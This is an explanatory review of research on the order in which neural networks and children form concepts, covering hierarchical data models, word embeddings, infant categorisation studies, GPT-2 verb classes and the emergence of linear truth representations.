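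Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks on real data and testing them throughout training on altered data. If a network relies only on simple statistics, giving a truck image the mean and covariance of the frog class should make the network classify it as a frog. About 1,000 steps into training, one type of image network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics they had been given, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The effect faded with further training.

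The equivalent statistics in text are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs, and longer runs. Belrose and colleagues generated two kinds of nonsense text, one with realistic single-token frequencies and one with realistic pair frequencies, and measured the loss of the Pythia models on both. The loss on the single-token text reached its low point first, but both low points fell between steps 64 and 256, within the first 0.2% of training. The loss then rose until about step 1,000. It fell again after that, probably because the models had learned to pick up the pattern of the nonsense from earlier in each sequence. Different random starts gave nearly the same curves.

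### Classes generated from parts

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces an artificial task called the Random Hierarchy Model to study how a network gets from the frequencies of tokens and pairs to a hidden category. Each example starts from one of n_c class labels. A rule replaces the label with a group of s high-level features, further rules replace each feature with s lower-level ones, and so on for L levels. The result is a string of s^L symbols. Similarly, a portrait is made of a face and a background, and the face is made of eyes and a mouth.

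Every label or feature has m interchangeable variants, and the program that generates the data picks one at random each time. The same group of symbols never stands for two different features, so the string always determines the class. The rules are also chosen at random, but they stay fixed for the whole dataset. The network is given only the strings and labels, and has to infer the features and rules.

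Cagnetta and colleagues found that networks with more than L layers learn the task from about

P* = n_c m^L

examples. They define P* as the smallest training set that brings the test error below a tenth of what guessing would give. With n_c = m = 8, the formula gives 8 × 8² = 512 examples for two levels and 8 × 8³ = 4,096 for three. It holds best for large m, so these are estimates.

Depth matters because the number of possible strings grows much faster than P* as levels are added. If s = 2 and each level has eight symbols, there are 4,096 possible strings with two levels and 16,777,216 with three. A deep network needs one in eight of these strings for the two-level task, but only one in 4,096 for the three-level task. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a training set proportional to the total number of strings, which soon becomes impractical.

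### Where the formula comes from

Take one pair of neighbouring symbols in a string, and let v be the number of different symbols at each level. There are m^L ways to get from a class label down to that position, and they lead to only mv possible pairs. Each pair therefore gets m^L/(mv) of them on average. Since the rules are random, the actual count varies by roughly the square root of that number, which makes each pair somewhat more common in some classes than in others. Relative to the average, the size of these differences is

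signal ≈ √(mv / m^L)

The network has to estimate the differences from P examples. On average, only P/(n_c m v) of them belong to a given class and have a given pair in a given position, so the estimate has a relative error of

noise ≈ √(n_c m v / P)

The signal becomes visible when it equals the noise, which happens at P = n_c m^L. With three levels and all the other numbers set to 8, each class would have a probability of 12.5% given a pair that carried no information. Given an actual pair, the probability of a class is typically between about 8% and 17%, and it takes around 4,096 examples to tell such differences from chance. Each extra level divides the signal by √m. Since the noise falls with the square root of P, the network then needs m times as many examples.

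Once the signal is visible, the network can use it to identify which pairs are interchangeable, because variants of the same feature occur equally often in each class. Treating interchangeable pairs alike in effect replaces each pair with one symbol and halves the length of the string. Repeating this L times yields the class. To check that networks do something like this, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped variants in the input and measured how much the internal activity changed. Once the training set reached about P*, swaps at the lowest level no longer changed the activity from the second layer on.

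The higher levels became insensitive to swaps at the same training set size as the lowest level. Networks trained on labelled data therefore do not learn the parts first as the training set grows. Fewer random choices separate the higher features from the label, so their signal is stronger, and a training set large enough to solve the lowest level is large enough to solve them all.

Cagnetta and colleagues also built a version of the task in which every group of symbols is equally common in every class. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, in some cases even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. The example of jailing the guilty or the innocent is a small case of the same problem, because neither the action nor the prisoner's guilt alone predicts the moral verdict. A nonlinear network can easily learn a case with two parts, but a case with many parts is practically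 impossible to learn by gradient descent. Real moral judgments are probably easier to learn, since words like "cruel" give partial hints.

### Predicting the next token

Language models train without class labels, and networks trained this way do learn the parts first. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, generated strings from the same kind of hierarchy and trained networks to predict the last symbol from the ones before it. The last symbol is most strongly correlated with symbols that share its immediate parent. The correlation falls by a factor of m for each level higher the nearest common ancestor is, because each of the two branches then includes one more random choice.

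A correlation is useful only if it exceeds the sampling noise. For ancestors at level ℓ, this requires about

P_ℓ = v m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

examples, so each level needs m² times as much data as the one below. In one experiment, Cagnetta and Wyart used three levels with v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2. Their formulas give the following stages:

| Levels learned | Preceding symbols the network can use | Examples needed | Average number of possible last symbols |
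|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1 | about 340 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 3 | about 22,000 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 7 | about 1.4 million | 1.7 |

As the training set grew, the test loss of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, fell in steps near these sizes. Cagnetta and Wyart also looked for the hidden features inside convolutional networks, which process neighbouring symbols together. Near each threshold, the activity stopped depending on which variant expressed a feature, but it still depended on the feature itself. This is close to an abstract concept forming at a predicted training-set size, because the representation ignores wording and keeps meaning.

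Real text does not come from a tidy tree, so Cagnetta and Wyart tested a looser prediction on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia, using single characters as tokens. In Shakespeare, correlations fall with distance t roughly as t^(−1.4), which implies that doubling the usable range takes about seven times as much data. Models with a short context stopped benefiting from extra data at the point this predicted. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) used only the statistics of the text, with no adjustable parameters, to predict how fast the loss falls with more data for models in the style of GPT-2 and LLaMA. Both tests concern the loss and don't identify which concepts the models formed.

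The formulas are in terms of training examples rather than steps, but the order seems to hold over training time too. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (*How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, 2024) found that transformers learn correlations over increasingly long distances during a single training run. The type of network also affects the timing. Cagnetta, Favero and Sclocchi (*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, 2025) found that convolutional networks whose connections match the tree improve faster with data than transformers do.

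### When the stages merge

The Random Hierarchy Model makes all m variants equally likely, but in real language some phrasings are far more common than others. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) dropped this assumption in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*. They trained small transformers to predict the last of four symbols produced by a two-level grammar, and varied how many rules each symbol uses in practice.

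In a dense grammar, many rules are in common use, and their number grows with the vocabulary size V. The transformer trained on this grammar first learned to predict the last symbol from its neighbour, after a number of steps proportional to V. It learned to use the rest of the context only after a number of steps proportional to V³. With 48 symbols, the loss stayed flat between these two stages while the training time grew about a thousandfold. In a sparse grammar, where each symbol uses only a few rules, the transformer learned everything in a single stage, after a number of steps proportional to √V.

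The parts-first order held only when many different combinations of parts could express a variable that depends on the whole context. When only a few could, the network learned the variable at the same time as its parts. If a composed concept usually appears in a handful of stock phrasings, a language model might therefore learn it as early as it learns those phrasings.

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, used the hierarchy to study meaning shared between languages. They generated two artificial languages with the same rules at the upper levels, which represent meaning, and different rules at the lower ones. Transformers trained on little data showed little similarity between their activity on a sentence and on its translation, but the similarity grew with more data. Doshi and colleagues' explanation is that a network must learn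 the rules specific to each language before it can learn the shared ones.

The two languages could produce similar activity without sharing a direction. A linear probe trained on one language worked on the other only if the training data included enough sentences that mixed the two, and halving the share of mixed sentences doubled the amount of data required. Without any mixed sentences, more data barely helped. If real models behave the same way, a probe for deception fitted on English text could fail in another language even though the model represents deception in both.

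### Word embeddings, where broad topics come first

For real text there is one well-understood case, and its order looks like the animal example again. word2vec, a method from 2013, assigns each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words found near each other get similar embeddings. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplified its loss until they could solve the training equations. If W is the table of embeddings with one row per word, training fits WWᵀ to a table M with entries

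M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

Here P_ij is how often words i and j occur near each other, and P_i is how often word i occurs. An entry is 0 if two words occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they occur together three times that often, and −2 if they never do.

Like the table of items and properties, M splits into modes. The model learns them one at a time, strongest first, and the formula for the learning time has the same form as in a deep linear network. Here, however, researchers can compute the strengths from a real corpus. Karkada and colleagues used two billion tokens of Wikipedia and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The strongest mode picks out personal names, which are typical of biographies, and the next two pick out government and geography. A military theme appears at about the tenth mode, and by the hundredth there is no clear theme. On a standard test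 of word analogies, the simplified model scored 65.1%, against 68.0% for word2vec, so the simplification seems to lose little.

Relations between words are more abstract than topics and take longer to form. The direction for the difference between "went" and "going" combines a few strong modes, many of them related to history or change over time, with a large number of weak ones. The relation becomes clearer as the model learns the strong modes, then less clear as the weak ones add noise. Yang and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in how consistent a concept's direction is across contexts.

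A model can also form a relation without direct examples. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains why word embeddings still solve analogies such as king to queen after researchers remove every word pair with that relation from the corpus. The relation is implicit in how each word co-occurs with the rest of the vocabulary. Filtering out the obvious examples of a concept may therefore not prevent a model from forming it.

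Word embeddings have no access to word order, and each word has one embedding whatever the sentence, so they cannot represent composed concepts.

### How the two orders fit together

In all of these theories, networks learn strong statistical signals before weak ones. The theories differ in how much signal an abstraction leaves in the data. In the evolutionary tree of Saxe and colleagues, properties rarely change from one branching to the next, so the oldest split leaves the strongest signal. In the Random Hierarchy Model, every level replaces each symbol with one of m random variants, so the top level leaves the weakest signal in the individual symbols. How abstract a concept is therefore does not by itself determine whether a network learns it early or late.

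On this account, "animal" comes early because many common words go with animals and few of those go with plants. A concept built from parts starts with a weak signal, which grows once the network represents the parts. In the Random Hierarchy Model, hidden features correlate more strongly with the symbol to be predicted than the raw symbols beneath them do, so the problem gets easier once a network has found the lower features.

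Some parts of this account are better supported than others. The ordering in deep linear networks has been proved under that model's assumptions. For word embeddings, Karkada and colleagues solve the equations exactly when the starting weights line up with the modes. They also give a derivation for small random starting weights, which they expect can be made rigorous but have not shown to be.

In 2023, Cagnetta and colleagues proved only that one step of gradient descent can find the lowest-level variants in a simplified network that sees a single group of symbols. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) extends the proof to deep convolutional networks that learn the whole hierarchy from labelled examples. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) covers more varied grammars, but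 its theory describes a proposed algorithm, not gradient descent. For transformers that predict the next token, the evidence is experimental. The study of sparse and dense grammars includes a derivation, but only for a linear model of two neighbouring symbols, and its V³ law for the full context is a fit to measurements.

No theorem covers a broad concept and a composed concept in the same network, so the common principle is an interpretation, and it combines two different effects. In a deep linear network, a weak mode is slow to learn even from noise-free data. In the Random Hierarchy Model, a weak signal cannot be detected until there are enough examples. Large language models probably face both problems, and it is unclear which matters more for a given concept.

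The strength of a signal also depends on the training method. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* describes a reweighted squared error under which a simplified language model learns all its modes at the same time. Adam, the method that Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta used, divides each update by the typical size of recent ones, which helps rare but consistent signals. They calculate that, for two neighbouring symbols in a dense grammar, the number of steps needed would be proportional to V² with plain gradient descent and to V with Adam.

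This account is an interpretation, but it can be tested on training checkpoints. A concept that can be recognized from single words should form before a related one that depends on how words combine, for example moral words before moral context. The gap should be wide when people can express the second concept in many ways, and it could vanish when they nearly always use the same few.

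## Children's concepts and the networks built to imitate them

The theory of deep linear networks began as an attempt to explain how children's knowledge develops. Saxe and colleagues summarise the evidence as a general rule that children learn broad distinctions before finer ones. Many experiments fit this rule, but three-month-old babies can tell cats from dogs, and toddlers usually say "dog" before "animal". The age at which a child seems to have a concept depends heavily on the test, much as the point at which a concept appears in a network depends on how it is measured.

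### Animals and vehicles before dogs and cats

In the 1970s, the psychologist Frank Keil asked children which statements were merely false and which were silly, such as "the chair is awake." The answers show what a child treats as a basic kind of thing, or ontological category. In *Semantic and Conceptual Development* (1979), Keil reported that the youngest children distinguished only a few kinds and that older children divided them further. These children could already talk, so their answers reveal little about how the first concepts form.

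Jean Mandler and Laraine McDonough tested infants of 7 to 11 months, who could not yet talk, in experiments described in *Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Infancy* (Mandler, 2000). The infants handled realistic models of animals and vehicles one at a time. An infant who examined a model from a new category for longer had presumably noticed the change. The infants distinguished animals from vehicles and, from 9 months, birds from aeroplanes, although all the bird and aeroplane models had outstretched wings. They did not distinguish dogs from rabbits. In a later experiment on dogs and cats, 7-month-olds failed, 9-month-olds showed the first signs of success and 11-month-olds succeeded.

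Another task tests what infants think a thing does. An experimenter gives a toy dog a drink from a cup, then hands the infant the cup and two other toys and watches which toy the infant gives a drink. Offered another animal and a vehicle, 14-month-olds almost always chose the animal. They chose a cat as often as another dog, but preferred another dog to a bird.

*Advancing Downward to the Basic Level* (Mandler and McDonough, 2000) used this method for actions that suit only one narrow category. For example, a child saw a bird go into a nest and could then imitate this with either a different bird or a rabbit. The table gives the percentage of trials on which the child's first choice was right or wrong. On the remaining trials the child did not imitate the action.

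| Age | Household objects (right / wrong) | Vehicles (right / wrong) | Animals (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 28% / 41% | 32% / 7% | 50% / 13% |
| 19 months | 69% / 25% | 82% / 13% | 50% / 50% |
| 24 months | 75% / 25% | 88% / 7% | 82% / 7% |

The results for household objects are the clearest. At 14 months, infants were as willing to wash a plate in a bathtub as in a sink. But when the wrong object was less closely related, such as a bed instead of a bathtub, they chose correctly on 66% of trials and wrongly on 12%. So they had a coarse idea of what the objects were for.

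Mandler and McDonough conclude that 14-month-olds did not make the narrow distinctions for animals or vehicles either, but this part of the evidence is weak. Each age group had only eight children, with two animal events each, and the 14-month-olds made eight right choices and two wrong ones. That result was not statistically significant, but this is a poor reason to think the infants saw no difference. The 19-month-olds' eight right and eight wrong choices are better evidence. The same children did well with vehicles, so they could match a toy to the one they had just seen. Mandler suggests that infants in southern California may learn about vehicles early because they spend so much time in cars.

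### Cats and dogs at three months

Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz (1993), in *Evidence for representations of perceptually similar natural categories*, found that much younger children make a narrow distinction, between cats and dogs. They showed infants of three and four months twelve photographs of cats, two at a time, for a total of 90 seconds. Each infant then saw a new cat beside a dog. Infants tend to look longer at what is new, and these infants spent 65% of their looking time on the dog.

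Infants who had first seen dogs showed no preference for a cat, probably because the dog photographs were more varied. When Quinn and colleagues used less varied sets of dogs, two more groups spent 63% and 65% of their looking time on the cat. The infants may have learned these categories during the 90 seconds, so the results don't necessarily show what they already knew.

Mandler replies that looking tasks measure perceptual categories, which concern what things look like, whereas concepts concern what things are and do. Quinn and colleagues also describe their infants' categories as perceptual. But according to Mandler, Quinn and Eimas later objected that there was no need to assume a separate conceptual process in infants. Other psychologists have proposed that infants separate animals from vehicles by appearance, such as by curved and straight outlines. Mandler answers that outlines would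 not explain how infants separate furniture from vehicles, or why they would assume that only curved things drink.

Experiments with photographs do not consistently favour narrow categories over broad ones. Markson and Spelke (2006), in *Infants' rapid learning about self-propelled objects*, review evidence that infants form both by three or four months, and note that there is no consensus on which features infants use. Mandler cites a 1998 experiment by Quinn and Johnson in which two-month-olds distinguished mammals from furniture but not cats from other mammals.

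| Task | Broad distinction | Narrow distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at photographs | Mammals and furniture: 2 months | Cats and dogs: 3 to 4 months |
| Examining models by hand | Animals and vehicles: by 7 months | Cats and dogs: 11 months |
| Imitating an event | Animals and vehicles: by 14 months | Cats and dogs: not at 14 months |
| Touching models in sequence | Animals and vehicles: by 18 months | Dogs and rabbits: not by 24 months |

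The broad distinction comes first in each row, but the age at which children make a narrow one ranges from three months to more than two years. There are exceptions to this order. In one study with photographs, three-month-olds separated tables from chairs but not furniture from vehicles. In another, with physical models, 12-month-olds separated cows from dinosaurs but not animals from vehicles. Mandler attributes the second result to the familiarisation phase having only half the usual number of trials.

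A looking task is a little like a linear probe, because success shows that the infant registers a difference but not that the infant uses it for anything else. An imitation task comes closer to testing use. Mandler lists other possible reasons why the tasks disagree, such as the finer detail in photographs and infants' interest in objects they can handle, but says that the exact reasons are unknown.

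### "Dog" before "animal"

Eleanor Rosch and colleagues argued in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976) that a middle level of category, called the basic level, comes first. People name a picture as a dog more readily than as an animal or a poodle, and "dog" is usually among a child's first words. In their picture-sorting tasks, even six- and seven-year-olds had trouble with broad groups such as furniture and clothing.

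Mandler objects that the sorting task mixed two levels. Children sorting shirts, chairs and cars could use either the difference between shirts and chairs or the difference between clothing and furniture. A fair test of the middle level would have them separate shirts from trousers. When Mandler and colleagues gave toddlers toy versions of objects from two categories and recorded the order in which they touched them, 18-month-olds separated animals from vehicles and furniture from plants, but even two-year-olds did not separate tables from chairs.

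The evidence from naming does not have this flaw, but a child can have a concept without having a word for it. Adults talking to children say "dog" much more often than "animal", and this alone could make children say "dog" first. Suppose that the four-item network from the exact theory also has to predict names, and that its training data give an item's own name 80% of the time and "animal" or "plant" the other 20%. When the network has separated animals from plants, but not yet the canary from the salmon, it predicts the same averages for both animals: 0.4 for "canary", 0.4 for "salmon" and 0.2 for "animal". The most likely names are narrow, although the network has learned only the broad distinction. If narrow and broad names were equally common in the training data, it would predict 0.5 for "animal" and 0.25 for each narrow name.

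Such a network would also give narrow names to the wrong animals. Children similarly call other animals "doggy". Quinn and colleagues describe a proposal by Carolyn Mervis that a child's first category of cats may include lions and panthers. An early word "dog" is therefore weak evidence for an early concept that covers only dogs.

### Rogers and McClelland's simulations

Researchers simulated this kind of development long before they had exact equations for it. The best-known simulations are in Rogers and McClelland's *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (2008), which summarises their 2004 book. Their basic network follows an earlier design by David Rumelhart. Given an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", it has to produce the correct completions, such as "grow", "move" and "fly". Unlike the networks in the exact theory, it has nonlinear units.

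During training, the network's internal activity separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. Rogers and McClelland explain this order by coherent covariation, the reliable occurrence of some properties together across many items. For example, all animals move and have skin. In the later exact theory, the strength of a mode represents the same idea. When Rogers and McClelland damaged trained networks, the networks lost specific knowledge before general knowledge, as people with semantic dementia do.

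The simulations offer an alternative to Mandler's two processes, since a single learning process can start from what things look like and come to group them by what they do. But a modeller's choice of inputs can strongly affect the order in which categories form. Mandler points out that in Quinn and Johnson's simulations of their own experiment, most of the inputs described facial features, which every animal had and no piece of furniture did. With inputs like these, we should expect the network to separate animals from furniture first. Rogers and McClelland's network has a similar advantage over a child, because the modellers have already divided its training data into items and properties.

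*Structured models of semantic cognition* (2008), a commentary on the book, argues that models with explicit categories and hierarchies can explain many of the same findings. It adds that the two approaches may be compatible because they describe the mind at different levels. If both kinds of model can explain the same findings, a match between a network and children is only weak evidence that children learn as the network does.

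Borsboom and Visser (2008) make the more basic objection that the networks merely sort things statistically, which requires no grasp of meaning, and so cannot explain how people understand anything. This is a serious problem for a theory of human meaning, but it matters less for studying when concept representations form, since these are by definition statistical patterns in a network's activity.

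### Do learners start with classes or examples?

Psychologists have a similar dispute about grammar. On abstraction-first accounts, children learn general patterns early and use them to learn individual words. Supporters cite evidence that young children can use a sentence's structure to understand it even when the verb is unfamiliar. They also cite errors such as "you can't happy me", which extend a pattern to a word that does not allow it. On exemplar-first accounts, children begin by storing particular phrases and generalise gradually. Supporters point out that young children often use a verb only with the nouns and structures they have heard it with.

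Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, tested which account better describes a language model. They used GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer, and followed it through 450 checkpoints over 400,000 training steps. They took sentences from Wikipedia articles, cut each one just before a noun, and recorded the model's probabilities for the next word. The verbs came from four classes:

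| Class | Number of verbs | Example | Typical next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| *to*-dative | 35 | gave burritos to the … | a recipient |
| Motion | 36 | goes to the … | a place |
| Reciprocal | 16 | speak with the … | a person or group |
| *spray–load* | 16 | sprayed the table with the … | a substance |

Jian and Manning compared the first class with the second and the third with the fourth. Both classes in a pair use the same preposition, so a difference in the predictions has to come from earlier in the sentence. For each verb, they averaged the model's predictions over all its sentences. They then measured the distance between any two verbs, with average predictions A and B, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

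D(A, B) = ½ Σ A(x) log(A(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ B(x) log(B(x)/M(x))

The sums run over every possible next word x, and M is the average of A and B. The distance is zero when the model makes the same predictions after both verbs and grows as the predictions diverge.

If the model learned one verb at a time, verbs of the same class should move apart before the classes do. Jian and Manning therefore tracked the average distance between verbs of the same class and counted the verbs that were significantly further from the other class than from their own. For *to*-dative and motion verbs, the class difference appeared 50 steps before verbs of the same class began to differ. For reciprocal and *spray–load* verbs, the two differences appeared at the same time. Verbs of the same class never moved apart first, and three runs from different random starts gave the same pattern.

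The distance between the classes peaked at about step 3,000 for the first pair and step 1,000 for the second, while verbs of the same class kept moving apart until the end of training. The probabilities of individual nouns followed a similar pattern. The probability of "airport", for example, changed in much the same way after different motion verbs until fairly late in training, but its changes after different *to*-dative verbs diverged from one another earlier.

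A 50-step lead is tiny in a run of 400,000 steps, and it could result from how the two measures work. The class measure is a statistical test that compares each verb with many others, so it might detect a small difference before the average distance within a class visibly rises. The evidence against learning one verb at a time is stronger than the evidence that classes come first.

Jian and Manning also tested whether pure memorisation could produce the same curves. They built a baseline that counted the words near each verb in GPT-2's training text, and fed it more and more of that text in place of training steps. In the baseline, *to*-dative verbs first moved apart and then came together before the classes separated. In GPT-2, the classes separated without this earlier movement. This rules out simple counting, but exemplar theories also allow learners to draw analogies between stored examples,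 which the baseline could not do. A better exemplar model might come closer to GPT-2.

The theory in earlier sections suggests a simple reason for the result. If dozens of verbs take a recipient after "to", examples of all of them strengthen the same pattern, whereas the model can learn what is peculiar to "bequeath" only from sentences that contain it. The model could therefore learn classes before individual verbs without any special preference for abstraction.

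In a second experiment, Jian and Manning tested two kinds of grammatical knowledge. One was whether a verb needs an object, as "astounded" does and "fallen" does not. The other was the gap in a relative clause. In "the person that they sold the land to", the noun that belongs after "to" is "the person", which has already appeared, but in "the person thinks that they sold the land to", that noun is still to come. In both cases, the model began to treat whole groups of verbs alike as soon as its predictions for individual sentences changed.

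GPT-2 learned relative clauses at different times for different types of verbs, however. The median onset was step 950 for reciprocal verbs and step 1,900 for *to*-dative verbs. A strong version of the abstraction-first account, in which a learner acquires the construction as a whole, predicts a single onset. GPT-2 seems to have learned at a level between the single verb and the whole construction.

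The three kinds of knowledge appeared in the same order in all three runs. The need for an object came before step 100, the verb classes after step 100, and relative clauses mostly around or after step 1,000. This fits the expectation that knowledge tied to single words forms before knowledge of how words combine. Jian and Manning caution that how common each construction is could also explain the order. They also note that Evanson and colleagues compared children and language models in 2023 and found a similar order, but saw the abilities develop gradually and in parallel.

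### What a parallel with children can show

Jian and Manning treat language models as existence proofs. GPT-2 started with no grammatical categories and still learned about verb classes at least as early as about individual verbs, so the same pattern in a child would not prove that the categories are innate. But the result does not show that children learn in the same way. It also comes from one small model trained only on English, using text that was not limited to what a child might hear.

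The order in which concepts form could also have different causes in children and networks. GPT-2 was trained on the same mixture of text throughout, so a late onset must come from what the model had already learned or how much data it needed. A child's surroundings change with age, as do the child's memory, attention and hand control. If an infant fails an imitation task at 14 months and passes at 19, any of these changes could be the reason, or the infant may have formed a new concept.

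Children and text models also learn from different evidence and for different purposes. Mandler suggests that an infant's first idea of an animal is of something that moves by itself and responds to other things. A text model is not trained on motion, so it has to learn what animals have in common from the words around their names. It also learns only what helps it predict the next word, whereas infants learn partly in order to act. We therefore cannot convert the age at which a child learns a concept into a training step. These studies cover objects, verbs and grammar, so we cannot infer from them even the order in which concepts such as truth or wrongdoing form.

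Researchers can run experiments on networks that would be impossible with children. Nobody can raise a child without cars to test whether Californian infants learn about vehicles early because they see so many, but researchers can make a construction rarer in a model's training text, retrain the model and see whether it learns the construction later. Jian and Manning leave it to future work to separate the effects of frequency from a bias towards abstraction.

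## Controlled experiments: how a truth representation and other abstractions form in small networks

Many things vary at once in ordinary text, so it is hard to tell why a model learned one concept before another. Researchers who write the training data themselves can change one thing at a time. They also know exactly which concept the data contain and how strong its signal is. The experiment of this kind most relevant to safety is about truth.

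Linear probes can separate true statements from false ones in many language models. The reason is not obvious, since the training text contains many falsehoods and the loss has no term for truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which says that true statements tend to occur near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. If it holds, a model can better predict the text that follows a claim that the moon landing was a hoax by giving more probability to another falsehood.

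They checked the hypothesis on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event by whether it happened. Of the 71,274 mentions with a certain label, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both have this label 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

The clustering is far too strong to be chance, but it may show only that some articles discuss several events that did not happen, rather than that false statements cluster. These labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place counts as certain-false.

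### What a network gains by tracking truth

Ravfogel and colleagues built a tiny artificial language to test whether co-occurrence can produce a truth representation. Each text has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects, such as countries, and y and y′ are attributes, such as capitals. Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from the full list of attributes. No word or style marks a text as false, so a network can recognise a false text only by knowing the facts.

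Tracking truth helps with the fourth token. Suppose a network has memorised every fact but ignores whether the first pair was correct. Its best prediction then gives the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spreads the rest over the whole list. A network that checks the first pair can do better, by being certain of the correct attribute in true texts and treating all attributes as equally likely in false ones. With a long list of attributes, this lowers the average loss by the binary entropy of ρ:

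H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

Tracking truth saves an average of 1 bit per text at ρ = 0.5, about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99 and about 0.011 bits at ρ = 0.999. At ρ = 0.99, most of the saving comes from the rare false texts. It is 6.64 bits on each false text but only 0.0145 bits on each true one, which averages to 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.08 bits per text.

### How true and false inputs come apart

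Ravfogel and colleagues first analysed a simplified one-layer network. In it, a token's activity is the sum of its own embedding, a marker for its position, and the average of what the layer adds for each token so far. Normalisation then rescales this sum to a fixed length.

Training gives the layer, W, opposite effects for a subject and its correct attribute:

W e_x = −α₁ e_x + β₁ u_g(x)

W e_y = α₂ e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂ u_y

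Here e is a token's direction as an input, u is its direction as a prediction, g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which attribute y belongs, and the α's and β's are positive numbers. For "France", the layer subtracts France and adds a prediction of Paris. For "Paris", it adds France and subtracts the prediction of Paris, so the two contributions largely cancel after "France Paris". For "Rome", it adds Italy and subtracts the prediction of Rome, so nothing cancels after "France Rome". The squared length of the combined contribution is therefore larger for a false pair by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

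A linear probe cannot detect this difference in length before normalisation. The activities for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" add up to the same total as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris", so no linear probe can score both true pairs above both false ones. Normalisation divides each vector by its length, which shrinks longer vectors more. This also shrinks the position marker, which was the same in every text before normalisation. In the simplest case, with every α and β equal to 1, the marker has a size of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 after a true pair and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 after a false one, so a probe can separate the two using the marker alone.

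The rescaling also makes the remembered answer for the second subject a larger share of the activity after a true pair, so the network predicts that answer confidently. It spreads probability more evenly across possible answers after a false pair.

### Facts first, truth later

In their main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained every part of a one-layer network, including the embeddings and the attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. They used 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99, with 128 texts per batch and five random starts. Within about 1,000 batches, the network had memorised the facts and was completing over 99% of true texts correctly. It predicted the memorised attribute just as confidently in false texts, which usually ended with a different one.

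A linear truth representation appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches of training. By then the network had seen nearly a million texts, of which fewer than 10,000 were false. As in the simplified network, the probe worked only on the network's activity after normalisation.

Some delay is unavoidable because a network cannot recognise "France Rome" as false before it has learned the capital of France, but this accounts for only the first 1,000 batches. The small reward for tracking truth could explain much of the rest, and higher values of ρ did delay the onset further. The reward falls about sevenfold from ρ = 0.99 to ρ = 0.999, though the representation still formed. But H₂(ρ) measures the value of the finished representation, not how fast gradient descent will find it. Ravfogel and colleagues leave a theory of the timing to future work.

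The reward does not fully explain why the representation forms. When ρ = 1, every text is true and the reward is zero, yet the simplified network, with its attention fixed, still formed the representation as a side effect of learning the facts with normalisation in place. The fully trained network, whose attention could change, learned to ignore the first pair and never formed the representation. The occasional false text may therefore matter mainly because it keeps the network attending to the first pair.

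The network began to lower its confidence after false pairs at roughly the same time as the probe began to work. This is the least encouraging result for oversight, because an observer would have had little time to read the truth representation before the network used it.

### From four tokens to real language models

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as where people work and which languages they speak. They made some sentences false by swapping in another answer of the same type, then paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. Small transformers again memorised the facts quickly, then formed a linear truth representation and became less certain after false sentences. Each network learned only one type of fact, so the experiment does not show that a truth direction for workplaces would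 also work for languages.

They also tested Llama-3-8B, a fully trained eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, on sentences about the languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.5 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. A probe separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Adding a steering vector at layer 11, pointing from false to true, tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. These results fit the hypothesis and suggest that the model uses the direction, but they cannot show how the direction formed, because the model had already been trained.

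An appendix gives preliminary evidence on timing from Pythia-6.9B. Each input had four factual statements, and the first three were either all true or all false. The table shows how often the model completed the last statement correctly, how well a probe distinguished true preceding statements from false ones, and how much more uncertain the model's predictions were after false statements. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance.

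| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUC | Extra uncertainty after false statements (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
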